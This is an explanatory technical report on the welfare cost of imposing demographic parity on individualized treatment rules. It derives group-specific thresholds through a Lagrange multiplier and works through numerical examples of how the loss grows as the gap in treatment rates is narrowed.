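# What demographic parity costs when treatments are assigned by individual benefit

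## What is an individualized treatment rule, and what does demographic parity require of it?

An individualized treatment rule is a function that maps a person's characteristics to a decision about whether to treat them. A treatment here is anything a decision-maker can give to some people and withhold from others, such as a drug, a place on a training course, free health insurance, or a loan. Economists often call such a rule a policy or an assignment rule. The usual aim is to choose the rule that gives the population the best average outcome.

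Demographic parity, a criterion from research on algorithmic fairness, requires an individualized treatment rule to treat the same share of every sensitive group, meaning a group defined by an attribute such as race, sex or language. Rules built only to produce good outcomes often fail this test, because the people who would benefit are rarely spread evenly across groups. Requiring parity may then worsen the average outcome, and the cost of parity is the size of that loss.

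### Benefit, value and gain

Chen, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, use data from a US job training programme under the Job Training Partnership Act. The outcome is a person's total earnings over the 30 months after assignment to the programme, and the characteristics are education and prior earnings. A treatment rule here takes those two numbers and returns a yes or no on whether to assign the person to the programme.

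Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Larger numbers are better. Nobody ever observes both for the same person, so statisticians work with averages over people who look alike on paper. Write S for the sensitive group (0 or 1) and X for everything else on record. The individual benefit is

δ(X, S) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, S],

the expected outcome with treatment minus the expected outcome without it. Its technical name is the conditional average treatment effect. "Individual" is a slightly generous word for it, since two people with the same recorded characteristics have the same δ even if the treatment would help one and hurt the other. And δ can be negative. Drugs have side effects, courses take time away from paid work, and an analyst may also subtract the cost of the treatment, as Chen, Chen and Gao do in one version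 of their estimates.

The value of a rule d, written V(d), is the average outcome if everyone followed it. Let d equal 1 for people the rule treats and 0 for the rest. Everybody starts from Y(0), treatment adds Y(1) − Y(0), and going without adds nothing. So

V(d) = E[Y(0)] + E[δ · d].

The first term is the value of treating nobody, and it is the same for every rule. The second term is the rule's gain, which is the average of δ over the whole population, counting untreated people as zero.

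In theory, the best rule treats everyone whose δ is above zero and nobody else, which maximizes E[δ · d]. Its gain is E[max(δ, 0)]. Kim and Zubizarreta (2023) take this rule as their optimum in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*. Treating people whose δ is exactly zero would not change the value.

The gain is a better benchmark for the loss from parity than the value is, because the value includes a lot that no rule can influence. Personalization often adds only a modest benefit. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial, compares individualized rules with a fixed policy of treating everyone or treating no one. In its simulations, the individualized rule raised the probability of a good outcome by about 0.017 when benefits varied weakly between patients, and by about 0.056 when they varied strongly.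 A loss of 0.02 would look trivial next to a total success rate of, say, 60%, but it would exceed the entire advantage in the weak case.

The welfare lost to parity is also easy to confuse with regret, the standard measure of loss in this field. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the economics literature that grew out of Charles Manski's 2004 work, defines regret as the average welfare lost by following an estimated rule instead of the rule an all-knowing planner would choose. Regret comes from ignorance, so more data will normally reduce it. The welfare lost to parity is the difference in welfare between the rules that planner would choose with and without the constraint, so more data does not eliminate it.

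### Getting the value from data

Since δ and V(d) both involve outcomes that nobody sees, estimating them takes assumptions. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, a method for learning fair rules, rely on the same ones as most of the literature:

- **Consistency:** the outcome on record for a person is that person's potential outcome under the treatment he or she actually received.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
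- **Positivity:** people of every type had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without.

The last two hold by design in a well-run randomized trial. With hospital records or administrative data, researchers have to judge from how people came to be treated whether there is no unmeasured confounding, because the records alone can't confirm it.

Given these assumptions, an analyst can compute the value of a rule that nobody has ever used:

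V(d) = E[ 1{A = d(X, S)} · Y / π(A | X, S) ].

Here A is the treatment a person received, Y is the recorded outcome, and π is the probability of receiving that treatment given the person's characteristics. The indicator 1{…} keeps only the people whose treatment matches what the rule would give them. Dividing by π weights their outcomes so that they also represent similar people whose treatment did not match. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, π is 1/2, so about half the participants match any given rule and each of their outcomes counts double.

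### Three ways to write the constraint

The treatment rates in the two groups are p₁ = P(d = 1 | S = 1) and p₀ = P(d = 1 | S = 0). Exact demographic parity requires p₁ = p₀. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity* and note that it makes the decision statistically independent of the group. Parity constrains only these two rates, so a planner who treated the 40% of group 1 with the most to gain and a random 40% of group 0 would satisfy it.

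Exact equality is a lot to ask, so most work allows some slack. The treatment gap is the difference between the two rates, and the relaxed constraint is

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ ε,

where the tolerance ε is the largest gap the decision-maker will accept. Setting ε = 0 gives back exact parity. The choice of ε is a policy choice, and Cui and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the programme.

The constraint can also be a ratio, as in the four-fifths or 80% rule from US employment guidelines, which date from 1978 and were still in the federal code in 2024 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To meet the rule, the smaller of p₁ and p₀ divided by the larger must be at least 0.8. This is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically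 and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. Treatment rates of 4% and 2% differ by only two percentage points, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the 80% rule. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points, but their ratio is 0.89, which passes. The ratio is the stricter measure when a treatment is scarce and often the more lenient one when it is common.

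Large gaps in treatment rates can arise even in simple set-ups. In an example from Kim and Zubizarreta, the benefit depends on a single characteristic, and the sensitive group does not enter the formula for δ. The characteristic averages +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0 (with a standard deviation of 1 in both), and treatment helps exactly when it is above zero. The best rule therefore treats about 84% of group 1 and 16% of group 0. Their simulated sample of 100 people was even more lopsided, with fewer than 7% of group 0 treated.

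### Parity of decisions and parity of scores

Many rules use a score, usually an estimate of δ, and treat everyone above a cutoff. Parity can also be required of the score itself. The strict form of this requirement, which *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) states for numerical predictions in general, is that the score must have the same distribution in every group. Any common cutoff then selects the same share of each group, so strict parity of the score guarantees parity of decisions.

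Equal treatment rates do not imply that δ has the same distribution in both groups. Cui and colleagues give a small example in which δ is +2 or −2 in group 0 and +6 or −2 in group 1, with equal probability. The scores differ by group, yet the best rule treats exactly half of each. They argue from this that imposing parity on δ reduces value without any benefit in return. If the example is their only evidence, I would make a weaker claim, because replacing the benefits in both groups with a common +4 and −2 would equalize the scores and leave every decision unchanged.

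Kim and Zubizarreta use a looser version of score parity, which requires only that the group averages of the fitted δ lie within a tolerance of each other. Equal averages do not guarantee equal treatment rates. Suppose one person in ten in group 0 has a benefit of +9 and the rest have −1, while group 1 splits evenly between +1 and −1. Both averages are zero, but the best rule treats 10% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. From here on, "parity" means parity of decisions.

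### Why anyone imposes it

One reason to require demographic parity is distrust of the data. Cui and colleagues describe a physician who scores the health of minority patients too low, so the recorded benefit of treating them is smaller than the real benefit. The rule with the best recorded outcomes then withholds care from people whom treatment would help. Someone with this worry will not accept a loss in recorded outcomes as a real loss without further argument.

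Others want equal access for its own sake, however good the data are. In *FairITR*, Chen and colleagues appeal to the principle that access to social and economic opportunities should not depend on sensitive attributes.

Cui and colleagues call parity a legal requirement, which is a stronger claim than anything in the EEOC guidelines. Those let an employer keep a selection procedure with unequal rates after validating it for the job. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind their interpretive portions, with a projected effective date of January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The 80% ratio remains a usable definition whether or not those portions are rescinded.

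### A running example

In this example, a population consists of two groups of equal size. δ is spread uniformly between −1 and 3 in group 1, and between −3 and 1 in group 0. The units don't matter, but they could be thousands of dollars in yearly earnings. The decision-maker knows δ exactly, may use the group label, and has enough places for everyone.

The unconstrained rule treats everyone with δ above zero. In group 1, three quarters of the interval lies above zero, so the rule treats 75% of people. Benefits among those treated are spread evenly from 0 to 3 and average 1.5, so the gain per member of the group is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. In group 0, the rule treats only 25% of people, with an average benefit of 0.5, so the gain per member is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

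| | Range of δ | Average δ | Share treated | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −1 to 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.125 |
| Group 0 | −3 to 1 | −1 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Everyone | −3 to 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.625 |

The treatment gap is 50 percentage points, and the ratio of the rates is one third, far below four-fifths.

Treating nobody or treating everybody would satisfy parity, but neither produces any gain. If everybody is treated, the average benefit of +1 in group 1 cancels the average of −1 in group 0. Achieving the full gain of 0.625 requires treating 75% of one group and 25% of the other, which violates parity. The question is how much of that gain the decision-maker must give up to make the two rates equal.

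## How does a Lagrange multiplier find the best rule under parity?

Without a parity constraint, the decision-maker can decide person by person, treating anyone whose δ is above zero. Parity links the decisions, because how many members of group 1 the rule may treat depends on how many members of group 0 it treats. The usual way to remove this link is to penalize the treatment gap, using a weight ω called a Lagrange multiplier. With the right ω, the decision-maker can again decide person by person and still arrive at the best rule that satisfies parity. Cui and colleagues derive the rule this way for decision-makers who may use the group label S.

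### The treatment gap as a weighted average

Let p, without a subscript, be group 1's share of the population, so that group 0's share is 1 − p. The symbols p₁ and p₀ still stand for the two treatment rates. Give each person a weight that depends only on the group:

ψ(S) = 1/p in group 1, and ψ(S) = −1/(1 − p) in group 0.

Now average ψ(S) · d over the whole population. Group 1 contributes p × (1/p) × p₁, which is p₁. Group 0 contributes (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × p₀, which is −p₀. So

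E[ψ(S) · d] = p₁ − p₀,

which is the treatment gap.

The weights reflect how far a single treatment moves each group's rate. In a town of 1,000 people with 200 in group 1, ψ is 5 for group 1 and −1.25 for group 0. Treating one more person raises the rate by 1/200 in group 1 but only 1/800 in group 0, the same four-to-one ratio as the sizes of the weights.

The gain, E[δ · d], and the gap, E[ψ(S) · d], are now both averages of some number times the decision d. The rest of the derivation depends on this shared form.

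### One price, two thresholds

Start with exact parity. The task is to maximize E[δ · d] subject to E[ψ(S) · d] = 0. The Lagrangian is the gain minus ω times the gap:

E[δ · d] − ω · E[ψ(S) · d] = E[(δ − ωψ(S)) · d].

Hold ω fixed for the moment. On the right-hand side, each person's decision affects only that person's own term, so the way to make the average as large as possible is to treat everyone whose bracket is positive and nobody whose bracket is negative. The rule is therefore to treat when δ > ωψ(S). Written out for the two groups:

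- in group 1, treat when δ > ω/p;
- in group 0, treat when δ > −ω/(1 − p).

A positive ω subtracts ω/p from the benefit of every treatment in group 1 and adds ω/(1 − p) to the benefit of every treatment in group 0. If group 0 has the higher unconstrained treatment rate, ω is negative, which raises the benefit counted for group 1 and lowers it for group 0.

The two thresholds, weighted by the groups' shares, sum to zero: p × ω/p − (1 − p) × ω/(1 − p) = 0. Raising the threshold for one group therefore always means lowering it for the other, and the smaller group's threshold moves further from zero. In the town above, the thresholds are 5ω for the smaller group and −1.25ω for the larger.

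### Searching for the price

Each ω gives a pair of thresholds, and we need the ω that closes the treatment gap. Let G(ω) = p₁ − p₀ be the gap under the rule with multiplier ω. Raising ω raises the threshold in group 1, so p₁ cannot rise, and lowers the threshold in group 0, so p₀ cannot fall. G(ω) therefore never increases as ω increases, which is the first half of Cui and colleagues' Lemma 1.

This makes ω easy to find by bisection. Suppose the unconstrained rule (ω = 0) treats too many members of group 1. Then ω = 0 is too low, and p times the largest benefit in group 1 is high enough, because at that value nobody in group 1 has a benefit above the threshold. Bisection tries the midpoint of this interval, checks the sign of the gap, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats. Twenty rounds shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

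In the running example the groups are of equal size, so p = 1/2 and the thresholds are 2ω and −2ω. Benefits in group 1 run evenly from −1 to 3, so the rule treats a share (3 − 2ω)/4 of the group. In group 0 they run from −3 to 1, and the share is (1 + 2ω)/4. Subtracting one from the other gives G(ω) = 0.5 − ω. The answer is plainly ω = 0.5, but a computer that can only evaluate the gap at one price at a time would get there like this:

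| Round | ω tried | Gap | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | −0.0625 | 0.375 to 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.46875 | 0.03125 | 0.46875 to 0.5625 |

At ω = 0.5 the thresholds are 1 and −1, and the rule treats half of each group:

| | Threshold for δ | Share treated | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
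| Group 0 | −1 | 50% | 0 |
| Everyone | | 50% | 0.5 |

In group 1, the benefits of treated people range from 1 to 3 and average 2, so the gain per member is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In group 0, they range from −1 to 1 and average zero, so the gain is zero. The overall gain is 0.5, compared with 0.625 for the unconstrained rule. The constrained rule excludes members of group 1 with expected benefits between 0 and 1, and it treats members of group 0 with negative expected benefits.

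Cui and colleagues infer from the falling gap that only one ω can solve the problem. That is slightly too strong, because a gap that never rises may still stay flat over a range of ω, for instance when nobody's benefit is close to either threshold. The error is harmless, because neither treatment rate changes where the gap is flat, so every ω in that range produces the same decisions.

### What a tolerance changes

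With a tolerance ε, the constraint |p₁ − p₀| ≤ ε is really two constraints, one for a gap in each direction. Each has its own multiplier, λ or μ, and neither may be negative. The decisions depend only on the difference λ − μ, so Cui and colleagues call that difference ω and carry on as before. Their Theorem 1 has three cases:

- If the unconstrained gap is already within the tolerance, ω = 0 and the best rule does not change.
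- If the unconstrained gap is above ε, choose ω > 0 so that G(ω) = ε.
- If it is below −ε, choose ω < 0 so that G(ω) = −ε.

So the search is the same, except that it targets the largest gap in treatment rates the decision-maker will accept instead of a gap of zero. In the running example, ε = 0.1 gives ω = 0.4, thresholds of 0.8 and −0.8, treatment rates of 55% and 45%, and a gain of 0.545. Any tolerance of 0.5 or more leaves ω at zero. The multiplier is also the value gained per unit of extra tolerance.

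Moving ω away from zero can only reduce value. As ω rises above zero, the rule stops treating some people in group 1, all of whom have positive benefits, and starts treating some people in group 0, all of whom have negative benefits. This is the second half of Lemma 1. The best ω is therefore the one closest to zero that brings the gap within the tolerance.

### Why no other rule does better

Lemma 1 compares threshold rules only with one another. A short argument shows that no other kind of rule does better.

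Take the case where ω ≥ 0, and let d* be the threshold rule whose gap is exactly ε. Let d be any other rule whose gap is ε or less. For every person,

(δ − ωψ(S)) · d* ≥ (δ − ωψ(S)) · d,

because d* collects every positive bracket and skips every negative one. Averaging over the population gives

E[δ · d*] − ω × (gap of d*) ≥ E[δ · d] − ω × (gap of d).

Since the gap of d* is ε, moving the ω terms to one side gives

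E[δ · d*] − E[δ · d] ≥ ω × (ε − gap of d) ≥ 0.

The gain of d* is at least that of d, as the theorem requires. For negative ω, the same argument works with the labels of the two groups swapped.

The proof places no conditions on d, which could be a decision tree, a neural network or a lottery. Its only real requirement is that some ω produces a gap of exactly ε.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, use the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive the corresponding result for classifiers. Statisticians first used that lemma to design hypothesis tests that detect real effects as often as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms at a set level. Choosing whom to treat has the same structure, because the best rule makes the gain as large as possible while keeping the treatment gap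 at a set level.

### The same answer from one common rate

Another way to find the optimum under exact parity, which may be more intuitive, is to start with the groups' common treatment rate, q. For any q, the best rule treats the fraction q of each group with the largest δ, so we only need to choose q.

Let m₁(q) be the marginal benefit in group 1, meaning the δ of the last person treated when the rule treats the top share q of that group. Define m₀(q) in the same way for group 0. Raising the common rate slightly adds p × m₁(q) + (1 − p) × m₀(q) to the gain for each unit of q. Both marginal benefits fall as q rises, because the rule is working its way down each group's ranking. So the gain climbs, levels off and then falls, and the best common rate is where

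p × m₁(q) + (1 − p) × m₀(q) = 0.

In words, the groups' marginal benefits must average to zero. This is the same as the earlier finding about the thresholds, since m₁ = ω/p and m₀ = −ω/(1 − p). Once q is known, the multiplier is ω = p × m₁(q).

For the running example, m₁(q) = 3 − 4q and m₀(q) = 1 − 4q. Their average, 2 − 4q, is zero at q = 50%. The gain at a common rate q is 2q − 2q², which is 0.5 at q = 50%. The gain would be 0.375 if group 1 were cut to the 25% that group 0 had under the unconstrained rule, or if group 0 were raised to group 1's 75%.

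The best common rate depends on the groups' sizes, so it is not always halfway between their unconstrained rates. If group 1 made up only 20% of the population and the benefits within each group stayed the same, the best common rate would be 35%, much nearer to the larger group's unconstrained rate of 25%. This is because moving the smaller group's rate a long way loses less total benefit than moving the larger group's rate as far. The thresholds would be 1.6 for group 1 and −0.4 for group 0.

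*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach for a bank that lends to two groups at equal rates. Here δ is the bank's expected profit on a loan, which depends on the applicant's credit score. Scores come in whole steps, so the average marginal profit may jump from positive to negative without being zero. The paper's theorem therefore puts the best rate where the sign changes. If the average is still positive when the bank lends to everybody, lending to everybody is optimal, and if it is negative from the start, lending to nobody is.

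The method also works when parity allows the two groups' treatment rates to differ by up to a tolerance ε. If group 1's unconstrained rate exceeds group 0's by more than ε, the best rule treats group 0 at rate q and group 1 at rate q + ε, where q is the rate at which the marginal benefits average to zero.

The planner should stop expanding treatment only when the next pair of treatments does more harm than good overall, so the floor of zero belongs on the average of the two groups' marginal benefits. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) also ranks people within each group, in a problem where a budget caps the share of people the planner can select, but its formula puts the floor on each group's threshold. In the running example with a cap of 50%, group 0's threshold should be −1. The floor raises it to 0, so the rule treats 50% of group 1 but only 25% of group 0. The formula guarantees parity only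 if both groups still have non-negative marginal benefits at the capped rate.

### When many people are tied

Cui and colleagues assume that the gap changes continuously with ω. This is reasonable when δ depends on something finely graded, such as income. If the records hold only a few coarse characteristics, many people share the same δ, and the gap jumps when a threshold crosses that value.

Suppose two groups are the same size. In group 1, 60% of people have δ = 2 and 40% have δ = −2. In group 0, 20% have δ = 2 and 80% have δ = −1. The unconstrained rule treats 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, for a gain of 0.8. As ω rises from zero, the gap in treatment rates stays at 40 percentage points until ω reaches 0.5. Just beyond that, group 0's threshold drops below −1, so the rule treats all of group 0 and the gap becomes −40 points. No ω makes the gap zero. If the rule must treat people with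 the same group and the same δ alike, it can achieve parity only by treating nobody or everybody, and either way the gain is zero.

A lottery recovers most of the loss. With ω = 0.5, the rule treats everyone above their group's threshold and a randomly chosen half of the group 0 members exactly on theirs. Both groups' treatment rates are now 60%, and the gain is 0.6. The proof of optimality still holds because the bracketed term is zero for a person exactly on the threshold, so treating them or not leaves the Lagrangian unchanged.

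Work on fair classification also uses randomness to handle ties. The optimal rule in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) has a threshold for each group and a selection probability for people whose score equals it. Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025), in *Set to Be Fair*, instead add a tiny random number to every estimated score, which removes ties and makes a separate lottery unnecessary.

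### More than two groups

Cui and colleagues treat S as binary and leave sensitive attributes with several categories to future work. For exact parity with k groups, equal rates amount to k − 1 separate equations, each with its own multiplier. Zeng and colleagues state the result for classifiers, and it carries over directly to treatments. If πₛ is group s's share of the population, the rule treats a member of group s when δ > γₛ/πₛ, where the γₛ add to zero across the groups. With two groups, γ₁ = ω and γ₀ = −ω, which gives the original thresholds.

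Exact parity leaves only one common rate to choose, even with more than two groups, so there is no need to search over several multipliers at once. Suppose half the population belongs to group 1 of the running example, a quarter to group 0, and a quarter to a third group whose benefits run evenly from −2 to 2. At a common rate q, the marginal benefits are 3 − 4q, 1 − 4q and 2 − 4q. Their population-weighted average is 2.25 − 4q, which reaches zero at the best common rate, 56.25%. The thresholds at that rate are 0.75, −1.25 and −0.25, and the multipliers follow from them.

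This still works when parity allows a tolerance. If no two groups' rates may differ by more than ε, all the rates must fit in a band of width ε. For any position of the band, each group's best rate is the one in the band closest to its unconstrained optimum. The decision-maker only has to search for the best position.

Other problems need many multipliers at once. Cohen and colleagues study classifiers that return a set of candidate labels instead of a single label. They require parity for every label and limit the average size of the set. They therefore need one multiplier for each combination of group and label, plus one for the size limit, and they find them all by minimizing a single convex function.

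### How new the result is

Cui and colleagues say their paper is, to the best of their knowledge, the first to impose demographic parity directly on individualized decision rules without relaxing it. The mathematics is older, though. Liu and colleagues gave the optimal equal-rate rule for lending in 2018, and the bank in their paper faces the same problem as a planner who knows δ. Zeng and colleagues trace the use of one threshold per group to a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and others, which did not work out where the thresholds lie.

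Zeng and colleagues' formula for classifiers is Cui and colleagues' rule in different notation. A classifier predicts a yes or a no, such as whether a borrower will repay. If the probability of a yes is η, predicting yes instead of no changes the expected accuracy by 2η − 1. Substituting 2η − 1 for δ turns the condition δ > ωψ(S) into η > 1/2 + ωψ(S)/2, which is Zeng and colleagues' threshold.

Cui and colleagues say that they borrow the Lagrangian step from a 2018 method by Wang, Fu and Zeng (Donglin Zeng also co-wrote the 2026 paper). That method maximizes the benefit of a treatment rule while capping its average risk. The same algebra leads to treating a patient when the expected benefit exceeds a multiplier times the added risk. In the parity problem, ψ(S) takes the place of the added risk. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and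 colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to treatments that doctors choose in several stages. Its main application is type 2 diabetes, where intensive insulin therapy can control blood sugar better but causes more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

The nearest rival is Zhou, whose planner can only encourage people to take a treatment, for instance with a text message reminding them to renew their food benefits. Parity there applies to the share of each group that actually takes the treatment. Zhou's rule encourages a person when

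κ × (δ − λψ(S)) > 0,

where λ is the multiplier and κ is the amount by which encouragement raises that person's chance of taking the treatment. If everyone does as the planner recommends, κ is 1 and the rule matches Cui and colleagues'. Zhou finds λ by minimizing a function instead of by bisection. With full compliance, that function is the average of the positive part of δ − λψ(S), plus λε. Its slope is ε − G(λ), so it bottoms out where the gap equals ε, and the two procedures agree.

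Zhou first posted the paper in September 2023 and has revised it since, so the date alone doesn't show who had this result first. Cui and colleagues' claim is safest if limited to exact parity of treatment decisions when the planner assigns the treatment directly and has to estimate δ from data.

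## How large is the loss, and when is it zero?

In the running example, exact parity lowers the gain from 0.625 to 0.5, a loss of 0.125, or a fifth of the gain possible without the constraint. *Optimal Transport Learning* (Cui, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for such a loss. It averages |δ|, the size of the benefit or harm, over everyone whose treatment differs from what the best unconstrained rule would give them, counting everyone else as zero. Someone who would gain 0.7 from treatment but goes without it adds 0.7 to the total, as does someone who loses 0.7 by being treated. In the running example, parity changes the decision for a quarter of each group, and |δ| averages 0.5 among those people, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

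We can use this formula only if we already know whose treatment changes. To predict the loss from a few features of the population, we use the multiplier ω instead. The derivations below are this report's own, not published results, but the idea that a multiplier measures a marginal cost is standard in economics, where such a multiplier is called a shadow price.

### The cost of narrowing the gap a little more

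Write V*(ε) for the best value attainable with tolerance ε, and ω(ε) for the multiplier at that tolerance. Suppose group 1 has the higher unconstrained treatment rate, so that ω is never negative. The proof that the threshold rule is optimal contained this inequality, for any other rule d:

V*(ε) − V(d) ≥ ω(ε) × (ε − gap of d).

The inequality still holds when the gap of d is larger than ε. So let d be the best rule at a looser tolerance ε′, no larger than the unconstrained gap. Its gap is exactly ε′, and the inequality puts a ceiling on how much value the looser tolerance can add. Swapping the roles of the two rules gives a floor. Together,

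ω(ε′) × (ε′ − ε) ≤ V*(ε′) − V*(ε) ≤ ω(ε) × (ε′ − ε).

As ε′ approaches ε, the two ends meet if ω has no jump at ε, so the slope of V* at ε is ω(ε). If group 0 has the higher unconstrained rate, ω is negative and the slope is |ω(ε)| instead.

Let Δ be the unconstrained gap. The total loss at tolerance ε is the sum of these slopes, or the area under ω between ε and Δ. Under exact parity, ε = 0, so the loss is the area from 0 to Δ. In the running example, ω(ε) = 0.5 − ε is a straight line, so the area is a triangle and the loss is (0.5 − ε)²/2.

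| Tolerance ε | ω | Cost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.080 | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 20% |

Closing the first ten percentage points of the gap causes a loss of 0.005, and closing the last ten adds 0.045, nine times as much. Halving the gap causes a loss of 0.031, a quarter of the loss from closing it completely. The early reductions cause little loss because they change the decision only for people whose benefit is close to zero. Further reductions require withholding treatment from people who would gain more and treating people who would lose more.

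Under the four-fifths rule, the loss is about 0.075, which is 60% of the loss under exact parity. The rule limits the ratio of the treatment rates instead of their difference, so its best thresholds are slightly different (about 0.68 for group 1 and −0.85 for group 0). They produce treatment rates of 58% and 46%.

The curve bends this way in every population because ω never rises as the tolerance grows. To see why, suppose a planner flips a coin for each person to choose between the unconstrained rule and the exact-parity rule. The gap is then half of Δ, and the loss is half the loss under exact parity. The best rule with that gap must do at least as well, so halving the gap never requires more than half the loss under exact parity.

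Zeng and colleagues describe the corresponding curve for classifiers and note that a stricter limit on disparity cannot raise accuracy. The bend also means that each further equal reduction in disparity causes at least as large a loss as the one before. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the bend to trace the whole curve for classifiers by varying the multiplier. For treatment rules, an analyst can likewise step through values of ω and record the gap and the gain at each one, instead of fixing ε and searching for ω.

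### Fines, and a simple ceiling on the cost

ω can also be thought of as a fine. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies an institution that chooses whom to select and pays a penalty that depends on the gap. If the fine is λ per unit of gap, the institution narrows the gap as long as it loses less than λ per unit by doing so. In the running example, a fine of 0.25 would leave a gap of 25 points, and a fine of 0.5 would secure exact parity. A fine proportional to the square of the gap never secures exact parity, however large it is, because the saving from each further unit of narrowing approaches zero as the gap closes, while the loss from narrowing stays above zero.

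Montaseri and Gohari assume that the benefit takes only a limited number of values, none of them zero. Even the first reduction then has a price. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have benefits of −2, −1 or 2:

| | Benefit −2 | Benefit −1 | Benefit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Group B | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The best unconstrained rule selects 60% of A and 40% of B, for a gain of 1. Selecting the 10% of B with a benefit of −1 narrows the gap with the least loss, closing ten points and reducing the gain by 0.05. Closing the other ten points requires changing decisions for people whose benefit is 2 or −2, which reduces the gain by another 0.1. The multiplier therefore rises in steps, from 0.5 to 1, and exact parity reduces the gain by 0.15 in total. Consistent with this, Montaseri and Gohari find that a penalty below 0.5 changes nothing and one above 1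 produces complete parity.

They also test their theory on records of 17,921 white and 3,485 non-white law students. They treat admission as the decision and define its benefit as a student's grade average minus 2.95. Grades come in steps of 0.1, so the benefits closest to zero are 0.05 and −0.05. Non-white students make up about 16% of the total, so by their formula the first reduction in the gap lowers the average benefit by about 0.008 per unit of gap. A penalty of 0.03 left some gap, and a penalty of 0.05 removed it.

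Numbers like these put a ceiling on the total cost. Since ω is largest at ε = 0, the area under it fits inside a rectangle of height ω(0) and width Δ:

cost of exact parity ≤ ω(0) × Δ.

For the law students, ω(0) is at most 0.05, so parity lowers the gain by at most 0.05 grade points per student in the pool, however wide the gap. In the running example, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, twice the actual loss. The bound is exact in the earlier example with many tied benefits, where ω stays at 0.5 across the whole gap of 40 percentage points and the gain falls by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

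The multiplier also implies a value judgement. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) shows that a lender who maximizes profit under a parity constraint acts like one who weighs profit against welfare. The constraint determines the welfare weights, which are positive for members of the disadvantaged group and negative for members of the other. In the running example, exact parity amounts to adding a bonus of 1 to every treatment in group 0 and a penalty of 1 to every treatment in group 1. A planner who considers these adjustments too large should choose a larger tolerance.

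### An approximation from three numbers

The area under ω depends on how many people have benefits near zero. Let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of δ at zero in the two groups. A density of 0.25 means that about 2.5% of the group has a benefit between 0 and 0.1.

Raising ω from zero moves group 1's threshold up to ω/p, which removes a share of about f₁ω/p from treatment. It also moves group 0's threshold down to −ω/(1 − p), which adds a share of about f₀ω/(1 − p). The gap therefore shrinks by ω × k, where

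k = f₁/p + f₀/(1 − p).

Closing the whole gap requires ω ≈ Δ/k. If ω falls in a straight line from that height to zero, the area under it is a triangle, so

cost of exact parity ≈ Δ² / [2(f₁/p + f₀/(1 − p))].

For a tolerance ε, replace Δ with Δ − ε.

The formula is exact when each group's density of δ is constant between zero and that group's threshold, as it is in the running example. In that example, both densities are 1/4 and p is 1/2, so k = 1 and the loss is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. If group 1 made up 80% of the population instead, k would be 1.5625 and the loss would be 0.08.

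The formula is less accurate when benefits follow a bell curve. In an example with two groups of equal size, δ has a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a mean of +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. The gap is 68 points, and the formula predicts a cost of 0.24, but the true cost is 0.18. The prediction is too high because benefits are more common between zero and each group's threshold than at zero, so a smaller shift in the thresholds closes the gap. Where the density changes quickly, the average density between zero and the threshold gives a better estimate than the density at zero.

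### When parity costs nothing

Since treating people whose δ is exactly zero doesn't change the value, each group's best treatment rate can lie anywhere from the share with δ > 0 to the share with δ ≥ 0. Exact parity is free when the two groups' ranges have a rate in common, and only then. (As with tied benefits, hitting that rate may take a lottery.) With a tolerance, it is enough for the ranges to come within ε of each other. This covers several cases:

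- The same share of each group benefits. The unconstrained rule then already satisfies parity, even if one group's benefits are much larger, as in Cui and colleagues' example with benefits of +2 or −2 in one group and +6 or −2 in the other.
- The unconstrained gap is within the tolerance, so the best rule doesn't change. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) has the same result for classifiers.
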